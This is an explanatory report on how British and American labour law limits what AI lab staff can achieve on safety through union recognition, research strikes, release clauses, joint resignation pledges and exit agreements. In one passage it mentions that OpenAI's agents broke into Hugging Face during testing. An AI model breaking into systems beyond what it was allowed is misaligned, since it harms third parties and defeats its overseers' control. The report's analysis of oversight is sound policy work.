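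The union and the employer then usually agree on the bargaining unit, the group of staff for whom the union would negotiate. If they can't, the committee decides, mainly on whether the unit is compatible with effective management. It also considers where people work, what their jobs have in common and whether the unit would split the workforce into small fragments. In the year to March 2026, the committee settled 13 such disputes and accepted the union's proposed unit in nine.

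The definition of the bargaining unit may matter more to safety staff than the ballot. Bot Mutiny describes the proposed DeepMind unit as about 1,000 people in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200 and doesn't limit it to any kind of role. If the unit covers only product work, a researcher who tests Gemini for dangerous abilities could be either included or excluded. Anyone outside the unit would have no vote, and the union would not bargain for them.

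Once the unit is settled, a union that has a majority of the unit's workers as members can ask the committee to grant recognition without a ballot. The committee can still insist on a ballot, for instance if it doubts that the members want the union to bargain for them. In the year to March 2026, there were 16 recognitions without a ballot and 11 ballots. An independent organisation runs the ballot, and everyone in the unit can vote, whether or not they belong to the union. A union that loses generally cannot apply again for substantially the same unit for three years.

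If the union wins recognition, it and the employer have to agree on a method of bargaining. If they can't agree, the committee imposes one, which takes effect as a legally binding contract. The standard method sets up a joint negotiating body with equal numbers from each side. The union submits a written claim, the employer meets the union and replies in writing, and the two sides hold further meetings if they disagree. A court can order an employer to follow these steps, and defying the order would be contempt of court. But the employer never has to accept the claim. The committee did not have to impose a method in the year to March 2026.

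The whole process can take a few months or more than a year. The rail workers' union RMT applied for recognition at Premier Rail Services on 22 April 2026, and the committee granted it on 3 September, according to its *Recognition Decision* (2026). If the DeepMind case moved at that speed, it would end in late March 2027. The CWU applied at an Apple store in Cambridge in May 2025 and learned in June 2026 that it had failed, according to another *Recognition Decision* (2026).

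### The votes needed at DeepMind

The unions need 100 members to meet the 10 per cent test if the unit has 1,000 workers, or 120 if it has 1,200. To ask for recognition without a ballot, they would need at least 501 or 601 members, respectively.

To win a ballot, the unions now need only more votes in favour than against. Before April 2026 they also needed the support of 40 per cent of everyone in the unit, so not voting in effect counted as voting no. The table gives the minimum number of votes needed in favour at different levels of turnout.

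| Turnout | Votes needed, unit of 1,000 | Votes needed, unit of 1,200 | Votes needed under the old rule, unit of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 151 | 181 | Impossible, with only 360 voters |
| 50% | 251 | 301 | 480 |
| 80% | 401 | 481 | 481 |
| 93.2% | 467 | 560 | 560 |

The organisers told Steinhorn that they hoped for a turnout above 50 per cent. At about 50 per cent, roughly 300 votes could oblige Google to enter collective bargaining covering 1,200 people. The old rule would have required 480 votes, or 40 per cent of the unit. Above 80 per cent turnout, the change makes no difference, because a majority of the votes is then more than 40 per cent of the unit.

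A win on a low turnout would be legally valid but might not achieve much. Google would have to meet the union about pay but not about military contracts, and it could reasonably point out that three-quarters of the staff had not voted for the union. Because the ethical demands depend on Google's agreement, the size of the majority matters more in this campaign than in an ordinary one.

### A heavy defeat at Rockstar

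The unions had a discouraging example that same month, when UK staff at Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, rejected union recognition in a ballot held from 12 to 26 November 2026. The vote was 75.3 per cent against, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Pooran, in *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*, puts the electorate at just over 1,544, which works out at about 355 votes for the union and 1,085 against.

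The union, part of the Independent Workers Union of Great Britain, had been visible and well organised. It had spent four months in meetings before management agreed to the vote. It was also supporting 23 former employees who told a tribunal that Rockstar had dismissed them for union activity, a claim senior company figures denied. Outsiders could not tell from any of this what the quieter majority thought.

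Suppose the campaign has 350 firm supporters in a DeepMind unit of 1,200, a slightly larger share than voted yes at Rockstar. It would win if fewer than 350 people voted against recognition, so turnout could be at most about 58 per cent. With Rockstar's turnout, it would lose by 350 votes to 768. The campaign therefore has to persuade undecided staff or rely on them not voting.

The comparison with Rockstar is limited, partly because its staff voted while the company was releasing Grand Theft Auto VI, probably the largest video game launch ever, and many may have felt more proud than aggrieved. Rockstar's organisers also campaigned mostly about working conditions, while DeepMind's start from objections to how customers use their work. LBC's *Staff at Grand Theft Auto developer Rockstar begin union recognition vote* quotes a union representative who wanted Rockstar staff to have "a meaningful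 say over our conditions" and to feel secure about their futures.

The military contracts could help or hurt the union in the ballot. Some well-paid researchers who see no need for a union to negotiate their salaries may vote for one because of Gaza or the Pentagon deal. But staff will vote only on whether they want the union to bargain for them. Researchers who support the contracts have a reason to vote no, and so do those who dislike the contracts but doubt that a union could end them.

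### What Google would have to bargain over

The campaigners want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics oversight body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Steinhorn says DeepMind's management argues that staff may negotiate only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts or technologies they work on.

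Google is broadly right about what the law can force it to do. The statute defines collective bargaining as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays, and the unions' request named the same three subjects, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. LBC adds that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be out of scope. But the statute also lets the parties add any other subjects they agree on, before or after the committee grants recognition. Google can therefore legally negotiate over an ethics body, but it is free to refuse.

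The campaigners reasonably answer that the formal scope of bargaining matters less than having an organisation that management must meet. A union already discussing pay with Google's managers can raise other subjects in the same meetings, and it speaks for hundreds of people whom DeepMind would struggle to replace. Steinhorn reports that the company is so worried about retention that it has had no layoffs in years. Whether this leverage is enough depends on how much Google values the contracts. Google might set up an ethics committee to keep its researchers, but leaving a Pentagon agreement would cost it revenue and probably anger the US government.

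Agreement can widen the scope of bargaining. According to Inquisitr, a yes vote at Rockstar would have led to bargaining over bonuses and pensions as well as pay and leave. Staff would also have gained a right to be consulted on future changes, including layoffs and the introduction of AI. Such a right would still give staff only an advisory role.

British courts presume that a collective agreement is not legally binding between the employer and the union unless it is in writing and states that it is binding. The campaigners would need to address this in any deal. Terms about an individual's job can still become part of each employee's contract, and employees can then enforce them. A right to refuse military projects could become enforceable this way, but a promise to create an oversight body probably could not.

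| Demand | Must Google bargain over it? | If Google agreed, who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Better pay, hours or holidays | Yes | Each employee, once it is in their contract |
| A right to refuse projects on moral grounds | Probably not | Each employee, if it becomes a contract term |
| An independent ethics oversight body | No | The union, if the agreement says in writing that it is legally binding |
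| The old pledge on weapons and surveillance | No | The union, on the same condition |
| An end to US and Israeli military use | No | The union, on the same condition |

The right to refuse is therefore the most promising of the ethical demands. It is easy to write into a contract, and Google could grant it without cancelling any business. But it would also be the weakest check on the company, because Google could give the work to someone else. Five refusals would stop a project if only those five people could do the work, but would have little effect if 200 people could.

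The ethics body would be more relevant to releases, but only if the agreement gave it real powers. The unions would have to settle who appointed its members, whether it saw test results before a launch, and whether management could overrule it. Google DeepMind's review councils already give advice, so a new body that could not delay a release would add little.

The statutory subjects may also be somewhat broader than they first appear. In a 2017 case between the pilots' union BALPA and the airline Jet2, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must bargain over pay, hours and holidays even when a proposal would not become part of anyone's contract. Much of that dispute was about rosters. By analogy, a DeepMind union could ask for a limit on overtime before a launch, or for a guarantee that nobody loses a bonus for declining a project. Google could refuse these requests, but it would have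 to discuss them. The union would find it harder to present a demand to delay a release as a demand about hours.

A recognised union also has the right to information it needs for bargaining, and can complain to the committee if the employer withholds it. The committee received ten such complaints in the year to March 2026. As long as bargaining covered only pay, hours and holidays, the union could probably ask for salary data but not for the results of a model's safety tests.

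### When a research strike would be lawful

Some DeepMind staff have considered a "research strike", in which they would continue routine work but refuse to do anything likely to significantly improve Gemini or another core product. Under British law this is industrial action short of a strike. Refusing to do part of the job usually breaches the employee's contract, and a union that organises the refusal can face an injunction and a claim for damages unless it meets certain conditions. Those conditions do not include recognition by the employer, so the CWU could organise lawful action now.

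The action must first concern a trade dispute, meaning a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates wholly or mainly to a subject on a statutory list. The list includes terms of employment, job duties, discipline and union recognition, but not a company's choice of customers. A research strike to make Google recognise the union would qualify, but one mainly to end the Pentagon contract probably would not.

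A demand for the right to refuse military projects falls between the two. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), broadcasting staff threatened to block the broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa because of apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled against them, but Lord Denning suggested that they could have had a trade dispute if they had asked for a contract term excusing them from such broadcasts. On that reasoning, DeepMind staff would have a stronger claim to a trade dispute if they demanded a change to their contracts instead of a change to Google's policy.

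Later judges were divided on how far that approach could go. In the *Universe Tankships* case of 1982, Lord Cross said that a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms by asking the employer to insert a term. But in 2003 the House of Lords found a trade dispute when teachers refused to teach a disruptive pupil, because they were contesting what their employer could require them to do. DeepMind researchers who object to tasks they are assigned would be in a similar position to those teachers. Researchers whose general work on Gemini later reaches a military customer would have a weaker case, because they would be objecting to what happens after their work is done.

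The union must also hold a postal ballot of the members it plans to call out, with a separate question about action short of a strike. A majority of those voting must agree. Turnout has traditionally had to be at least 50%, though the 2025 Act provides for ending that rule. The union must then give the employer 10 days' notice, and its mandate lasts for 12 months. Non-members can't vote, as they can in a recognition ballot, so a fairly small union could call a lawful strike.

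These steps would take too long if staff suddenly objected to a release. If safety testers learned on Monday that Google planned to launch a dangerous model on Friday, the union would still need several weeks to organise a ballot. Even with a mandate, it would have to give 10 days' notice, and the mandate would have to cover the same dispute. If the union had won a vote months earlier over a right to refuse work on models that fail safety tests, it could perhaps use that mandate during a longer dispute about a launch. Otherwise the testers would have to rely on management or resign.

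Employees who join properly organised action are protected from dismissal for taking part, but they may still lose pay. An employer can refuse partial work and pay nothing for it, if it makes this clear. If researchers start a research strike without the union's authority, Google could generally dismiss them without having to defend an unfair dismissal claim.

A research strike would also be hard to measure, because researchers normally go weeks without a breakthrough. Google might not know who was taking part or whether the strike was working. That would make it difficult to punish participants but also reduce the pressure on management to settle. Sofia Liguori, one of the two researchers who resigned in October, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their systems need continuous maintenance. If she is right, refusing to maintain the systems would hurt Google sooner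 than withholding new ideas.

### Reorganisations and changes of employer

A union is recognised for a particular bargaining unit, and the company controls most of the facts that define one. Before the ballot, an employer might hire or transfer people to change who can vote. The 2025 Act will limit this by freezing the size of the unit on the day the committee receives an application. The committee expected the freeze to take effect later in 2026, but it is unclear whether the freeze covers an application made on 12 November. It would also come too late for the responsibility staff whom Google was due to move out of DeepMind in September. These staff include people who test models for weapons risks, but they may fall outside a unit defined as DeepMind employees.

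After recognition, either side can ask the committee to review the unit if the business has reorganised or changed its activities, or if the number of people in the unit has changed substantially. The committee may keep the unit, draw a new one, or decide that the workers no longer form a sensible group. If a new unit is very different from the old one, the union may have to prove its support again. An employer that believes the unit no longer exists can give notice to end the bargaining arrangements, and the union has 10 working days to challenge the notice.

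If Google merged DeepMind's London product teams into a larger British engineering division, the union could go from representing all 1,000 people in its bargaining unit to representing 1,000 of several thousand. Google would have to persuade the committee that the old unit no longer made sense, and the committee might reject that argument if it found that the London staff still did the same jobs in the same building. But Google would decide when to reorganise and would write most of the documents the committee examined.

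When a business or an identifiable part of one changes hands, the Transfer of Undertakings regulations usually move its employees to the new employer on their existing contracts. A right to refuse military work would move with them if it was already in those contracts. Union recognition also moves, but only if the transferred part of the business keeps a distinct identity. If the new employer spreads the researchers among its own teams, it may no longer have to bargain with the union. The regulations can apply between two companies in the same group, so Google could not automatically avoid them by moving DeepMind staff to another subsidiary. They would not normally cover a researcher who simply accepted a different job at that subsidiary.

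Before a transfer, the employer must inform a recognised union. It must also consult the union if it plans measures that affect the staff. An employer that fails to do so may have to pay each affected employee up to 13 weeks' pay, which is a modest sum for Google. The union cannot veto the transfer, but it would learn of the plan in advance, which might have been useful to the DeepMind staff who opposed the responsibility team's move.

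If the bargaining unit still exists, an employer generally cannot apply to end imposed recognition for three years, and then it must show that recognition has lost support. A voluntary agreement reached while the unions' formal request is still active has similar protection for three years. These rules protect the union's right to bargain, but not every concession it wins. If Google agreed to an ethics body without making the promise legally binding, it could abolish the body while continuing to negotiate with the unions over matters such as holidays.

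## What a union or a joint resignation pledge could do at a US lab

Safety staff in the United States have also considered organising, but unions represent only 4.4 per cent of the country's workers in computer occupations, compared with 11.2 per cent of all workers, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

A 2026 online proposal called for AI safety researchers to form a union or, failing that, to pledge that they would all resign if their employer crossed stated limits. Its author had seen several companies attract researchers with safety commitments and later drop those commitments. A researcher who joined because of them can threaten to leave, but one departure is unlikely to change the company's plans. If she makes the threat and then stays, her next one will be less convincing. The company has more to lose if hundreds of her colleagues make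 the same threat together.

The author doubted that a union could win safety staff a binding say over releases. American employers don't have to bargain over business strategy, and team leaders may be ineligible to join. Many researchers would also risk losing a visa or a large sum in unvested shares, which they receive only if they stay long enough. A joint resignation pledge therefore seemed more realistic. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, disagreed with much of this, and the author came to see a union as more feasible than before. Other readers pointed out that union contracts can reduce some of the risks, for instance by protecting unvested shares or allowing dismissal only for just cause.

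### What a company must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act governs unions at private companies. A union gains the right to bargain if the employer recognises it voluntarily or if it wins a majority of votes in a secret ballot run by the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency. The employer must then bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", but it doesn't have to agree to anything. The Supreme Court held in *H. K. Porter v. NLRB* (1970) that the Board cannot impose a contract term on an employer that refuses it.

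The phrase "other terms and conditions" makes the American list longer than the British one. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained over replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. Justice Stewart agreed with the result but wrote that employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control".

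The Court set a firmer limit on what employers must bargain over in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company that ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the people who worked there had to bargain over the effects on staff, such as severance pay, but not over the decision to end the contract. *Organized Labor Is Key to Governing Big Tech* (Paslaski, 2024) lists the case among those that required bargaining over such a decision, which overstates what the union won. The Court also gave "product type and design" as an example of a choice that affects employment only indirectly. Releasing an AI model looks very much like that kind of choice.

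As in Britain, a union could still demand talks about overtime before a launch. It would have a stronger claim if the company wanted AI systems to take over its researchers' jobs, because that resembles the contracting-out in *Fibreboard*. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, recommends automation as an early issue for organisers, since it might attract colleagues who don't worry about AI safety. Automation is also a safety issue if AI systems that design their successors are harder for people to control.

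### Who would be eligible

The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors, defined as people who use independent judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline, promote, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who effectively recommend such action. A "team lead" who mainly coordinates technical work may still be covered, but one who decides promotions probably isn't.

In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the Act also excludes managers who make and carry out company policy, even if they supervise nobody. It applied this rule to professors in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), because they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded students and whom it admitted. The Court distinguished them from professionals who only apply their expertise to assigned projects.

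This means that the more influence safety staff have over releases, the weaker their claim to join a union. A tester who reports results to management is probably an employee whom the Act protects. If the company lets her decide whether a model may go on sale, she begins to look like the professors at Yeshiva. Even advice can count, because the Board said in *Pacific Lutheran University* (2014) that professors' recommendations amount to control if the administration almost always follows them.

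A collective agreement could reduce this risk by leaving the decision to an outside arbitrator. A tester who reports that her team has finished six of eight required tests is applying her expertise, and the contract determines what happens next. The Board could still disagree, especially if the same tester wrote the list of tests.

### Protests and strikes without a recognised union

Alexander argues that AI researchers can do without official union recognition. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees' "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which usually means two or more people acting together, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven non-union workers who walked out of their machine shop because it was bitterly cold.

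To be protected, the activity has to concern the staff's interests as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, even though the employer had no control over the veto. But it added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to qualify.

Protests about a product are riskier. In the *Jefferson Standard* case of 1953, television technicians had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute, and the Court allowed the station to dismiss them for disloyalty. *Waters of Orchard Park*, a 2004 Board decision, is a closer parallel to AI safety. Two nurses had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, and the Board held that the Act did not protect them because they had acted out of concern for the residents rather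 than their own working conditions.

Testers who publish a joint letter saying that a model endangers the public could therefore be in the nurses' position. They would have a better claim under this Act if they wrote that management gives them three days to do two weeks of testing and blames them when something goes wrong. Other laws may protect a report of danger.

Even a lawful strike is risky, because under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) a company may hire permanent replacements for employees who strike over economic demands. Replaced strikers keep a right to return when suitable jobs open up, but that could take years. Employees who strike over an employer's unfair labour practice can normally get their jobs back. The "research strike" that some DeepMind staff have considered would be particularly risky in America, where the National Labor Relations Act generally does not protect people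 who refuse part of their work while drawing full pay.

Alexander thinks these limits matter little because top researchers are nearly irreplaceable and firing dozens of them would be a public relations disaster. That may be true of people who know how to train the most advanced models, but it is less clearly true of testers. A company that finds its testers inconvenient may be glad if they leave.

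Alexander also suggests that unions at rival companies could make deals with each other. Executives worry that an agreement among companies to slow down would raise antitrust problems, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). In his example, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could instead promise each other to strike if either employer adopted a model design that is hard to monitor. Antitrust law gives unions more freedom than companies. But a union can lose its exemption by agreeing with one employer to impose terms on that employer's rivals, as the Supreme Court held in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). Alexander concedes that his example may be borderline legal.

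### A clause on safety evaluations

A recognised union at an American AI company could propose a clause that bars any release until the safety evaluation is complete and sends disputes to an arbitrator within five days.

The company can refuse to discuss a clause giving safety staff a binding say over releases, because the clause concerns the product. The union may ask for the clause, but under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958) it cannot hold up an agreement on pay and hours to get it, and it cannot lawfully strike for it. The union could accept a smaller pay rise in exchange, or the company might agree because it is struggling to recruit.

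If the company signs, the clause becomes enforceable. Suppose the company plans to launch a model on Friday. By Monday the testers have finished six of eight planned tests, and management declares the evaluation complete, saying the other two are optional. The union files a grievance, and the dispute goes to an arbitrator, who reads the clause, hears how the company ran earlier evaluations, and decides whether all eight tests were necessary. If the arbitrator orders the company to wait, a federal court will normally enforce the order without reconsidering whether it was right. The Supreme Court established that deference in 1960, in three cases involving the steelworkers' union.

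In the clause, "within five days" could be the deadline for sending the dispute to the arbitrator or for his ruling. If it only covers sending the dispute, the model could be on sale for weeks before he rules. The union could ask a court to stop the launch in the meantime, but federal law restricts injunctions in labour disputes, and courts make exceptions only in limited circumstances. The clause should say that the company will not release the model while a dispute is pending. This matters most if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, because it could not take the model back.

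The word "complete" is an even bigger problem. If the company's safety framework defines the evaluation, management can shorten the list of tests, so the union would need to attach the list to the agreement and require the union's consent to any change. The clause would also need a standard that the model must meet, because it only requires the company to finish the evaluation. Management could complete all eight tests, learn that the model helps beginners make a biological weapon, and still release it.

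The union holds the right to enforce the clause. If it drops a tester's grievance, she usually cannot take it to arbitration herself, so she depends on colleagues who may care more about the launch bonus.

The release clause is secure only while the agreement runs, which is often about three years. After that, existing pay and hours normally stay in place while the two sides bargain, but the company can drop the clause. The duty to arbitrate new disputes usually ends too.

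A sale of the lab may end the release clause sooner. In *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), a security firm took over guarding an aircraft plant and hired 27 of its 42 guards from the previous contractor. The Supreme Court held that the firm had to bargain with the guards' union but did not have to honour a contract it had never signed. A buyer in the same position would not have to honour the release clause, or even discuss it.

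| Event | Can the union still bargain? | Does the release clause still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Management regrets the clause during the agreement | Yes | Yes |
| The agreement expires | Yes, while it keeps majority support | No, unless the company renews it |
| A buyer acquires the company's shares | Yes | Yes, until expiry, because the employer is the same company |
| A buyer takes over the business and mostly employs the union's former members | Usually | No, unless the buyer accepts it |
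| A buyer takes the models but few of the staff | Usually not | No |

A union can protect its agreement in a sale by getting the company to promise to sell only to a buyer that accepts the agreement. If the company broke this promise, a court might block the sale or award damages. A company that only changes its legal form, as OpenAI did in 2025, would normally remain bound by the agreement because it would still be the same employer.

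### What makes a resignation pledge credible

A resignation pledge avoids most of these legal limits. Nobody needs management's consent to resign, and managers can sign too. But the signatories have to be willing to give up their jobs when the pledge calls for it.

Suppose 60 researchers sign, and each has $3 million in unvested shares. Anyone who resigns loses $3 million, whether she leaves alone or with everyone else, though the pledge makes it more likely that her sacrifice achieves something. To avoid leaving alone, the signatories might agree that nobody has to resign unless at least 50 of them do. Management could then defeat the pledge by persuading 11 people to stay, because the other 49 would no longer have to resign. Paying 11 researchers $5 million each would cost $55 million, which a large AI company might consider well worth spending.

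Keeping the signatories' names secret would make this harder. The 2026 proposal suggests that a third party could hold the names and tell the employer only how many people had signed. Management would then have to offer retention bonuses much more widely. But secrecy would also let signatories break the pledge without embarrassment.

Who signs matters more than how many sign. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, cites an AI technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a leading model, though it adds that the number has grown. Twenty of those people might worry management more than 200 other employees. If only safety staff signed, the company could lose its internal critics and keep everyone it needed to train the next model.

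Courts are unlikely to enforce the pledge. No judge would order someone to resign, and colleagues would struggle to prove what they lost when a signatory stayed. Signatories could deposit money that they forfeit if they stay, but a court might treat that as an unlawful penalty. The company could also dismiss at-will employees as soon as it learned that they had signed. Labour law might protect them if the pledge concerned working conditions, but a pledge about danger to the public would raise the same difficulty as the nurses' hotline call.

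Resigning could also force employees on visas to leave the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. One suggestion in the proposal is that non-profits could offer these employees jobs, since the annual cap on new H-1B visas doesn't apply to some non-profits. The cap is less of an obstacle than this suggests, because people already counted against it can usually change employers without being counted again. But the non-profit would need genuine work for them and enough money to hire dozens of expensive researchers at once. Funders could set money aside in advance, which would also make the pledge more believable.

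Some researchers do leave despite the cost. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his stock options vested. Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Neither case shows that 50 people would leave on the same day.

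### Who decides that the company has crossed the limit

The signatories also need to agree on when the pledge applies. Suppose they promise to resign if the company releases a model that gives beginners significant help with biological weapons. The company could offer the model to 500 selected customers and call it a trial, keep it for internal use, or choose testers who set a high bar for "significant". Each signatory would then have to decide whether this was worth giving up $3 million, and many would find a reason to wait.

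Signatories could name a judge in advance, perhaps a panel of outside experts, who could treat an evasive step by the company as a breach. Such a panel would need confidential test results, but the company has no duty to provide them, and employees who passed them on might break their contracts. Signatories could write the pledge so that a refusal to share results counts as a breach, but they might then have to resign over a safe model.

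A broader limit is harder for a company to evade, but it gives signatories more room to disagree about when the pledge applies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a pledge limited to releases would not have applied. A pledge covering "any serious loss of control" might have, but the signatories could have argued for weeks about whether OpenAI's response was good enough.

A threat of mass resignation is also badly suited to stopping gradual changes. A company can shorten one test, then weaken one safeguard, then move one team, without taking any step that justifies mass resignation. Signatories could prepare smaller responses, such as a public statement or a refusal to help recruit. They would give up less by carrying these out, so management has more reason to believe they would do it.

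A pledge works only once, because signatories who leave lose their access and most of their influence over the next release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people who think they are building something that might kill everyone should ideally stop and tell others to stop. Alexander prefers that concerned staff organise inside the companies, at least while the companies still need them. He expects AI to begin replacing researchers as early as 2027, which would weaken both a strike and a threat to resign.

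### What staff have achieved without legal rights

The best-known success came in 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) recounts that 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. Two months later, Google said it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles, which included a pledge on weapons. That November, 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day walkout over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end compulsory individual arbitration for full-time staff.

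Belfield attributes such successes mainly to a shared culture and a shortage of skilled people, which made AI researchers hard to replace. Consumer businesses like Google were also sensitive to bad publicity. He warns that more graduates could weaken researchers' position and that a larger workforce might be less united. Two Google employees had already seen the weakness of relying on protest, comparing fighting one project after another to "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

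Google's later conduct supports their complaint. Staff pressure had changed the company's policy, but it did not prevent Google from dropping the pledge less than seven years after the Maven campaign. In February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI circulated a letter calling for limits on military AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported just over 160 Google signatures, when Alphabet employed nearly 200,000 people. That count came early, and the letter is not strictly comparable with the Maven one.

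The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees formed in 2021, has tried to make such pressure permanent. It had more than 1,400 members in 2024, according to Paslaski, and wants a say in which projects Alphabet takes on and which governments it works with. The union chose not to seek official certification, which Paslaski sees as an advantage because it can campaign on any subject, whether or not the Act covers it. But Alphabet doesn't have to bargain with the union, so when Google dropped the weapons pledge, the union had no contract to enforce.

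A far larger share of the industry's leaders supported "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. An early count of 1,134 names included 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Fortune reported more than 1,300 signatories by 9 September. Anthropic also endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

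The letter is weak evidence of what staff can force a company to do, because it was a request to the government and several of the staff's bosses signed it. It did not commit any company to delaying a model.

In September, Coxon's posts about his resignation drew more than 100 million views, Kim writes, and staff at several companies urged executives to pause. Within days Amodei had called for slower development, and Altman agreed, The Irish Times reported. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but the Hugging Face breach had already alarmed many of the same people, and Altman had told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals. By November OpenAI had evaluators whom Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded". Alexander wants organised staff to demand that independent evaluators get the same access as employees by a fixed date. Those specific terms would let staff check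 whether a company had kept its promise.

Wiblin writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to this kind of pressure partly because they fear staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to recruit. Workers who are easier to replace have less protection. The Nation (2025) reports that Kenyan contractors who had screened violent content for OpenAI and Meta lost their jobs when they tried to organise.

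### Whether staff want more caution than management

Giving staff more power would do little for safety if most of them wanted faster releases. One participant in the online discussion *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* had talked to employees at major AI companies and thought they were less concerned about safety overall than their managers. Another discussion, *Unions for AI safety?*, suggests that researchers might want to move at least as fast as management because they enjoy the work or own shares. Some people reportedly left Google for OpenAI because they found Google too cautious.

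Employees without shares arguably have more reason to be careful about a risky release than the company's owners, who collect most of the profit while everyone shares the danger. That argument fits contractors better than researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic, many of whom own valuable stock, as OpenAI's staff did when they helped bring back Altman in 2023. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" suggest that many staff want more caution, but signing required little sacrifice and the signatories were self-selected. A confidential survey could measure how many staff say they would accept a three-month delay that cut the value of their shares by a tenth.

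The evaluation clause only allows the union to hold a release back, so even an enthusiastic workforce could not use it to speed one up. The greater danger is that the union would never use the clause, or would trade it for better pay when the agreement came up for renewal. In a bargaining unit of 1,000 people, 40 safety testers would have little influence over that choice. They could ask for a provision that lets any five testers send a dispute to the arbitrator without the union's approval. They could then invoke the clause while the agreement lasted even if their colleagues were indifferent, but the majority would still decide whether to fight for it in the next agreement.

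## Contracts that stop staff from criticising their employer

Staff who strike or resign over a model will want to tell the public why, but their contracts may forbid it. Confidentiality clauses protect a company's secrets, such as unpublished test results. Non-disparagement clauses forbid staff from criticising their employer, even if they reveal no secrets.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, announced on the forum LessWrong that he had resigned. He feared the company was putting speed ahead of safety. In May he added that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, giving up shares that accounted for about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group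 that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry.

The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on 17 May that the agreement barred former OpenAI staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, according to an extract on the software developer Willison's blog. OpenAI also gave people little time to decide whether to sign, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

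Vested shares are pay that an employee has already earned. A recruit who dislikes a contract can turn down the job, but these employees faced the choice after years of work. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

The practice apparently dated back to 2017, and the secrecy term helps explain why it took so long to become public. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online list of former staff and what they may say, notes that at least three people besides Kokotajlo reported not signing, including Chris Painter, now at METR. But Kokotajlo made his refusal public and said what it had cost him.

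OpenAI contacted him within three hours of Piper's article. The next day Altman apologised and said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He also said he "did not know this was happening", but Gizmodo reported that leaked documents cast doubt on this. In April 2023 he had signed the papers setting up the holding company for staff equity, which gave OpenAI almost unlimited power to take shares back. He was responsible for what he signed, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read every passage.

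OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the promise not to criticise was mutual. That exception probably affects people who negotiated their departures, and they may be the senior critics the public would most want to hear from. More than 500 people may have signed the agreement, but AIWI counts only five who have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Others may have had no reason to announce it.

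Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise OpenAI, but he still had to honour the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined, so he could not freely publish internal evidence to support his criticism.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, whereas many dangers of AI break no law. It asked AI companies to accept four principles:

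| Request | What companies have done since |
|---|---|
| Do not forbid or punish criticism about risks | OpenAI and Anthropic removed the clauses from their standard agreements in 2024; Google has changed its terms only for new hires |
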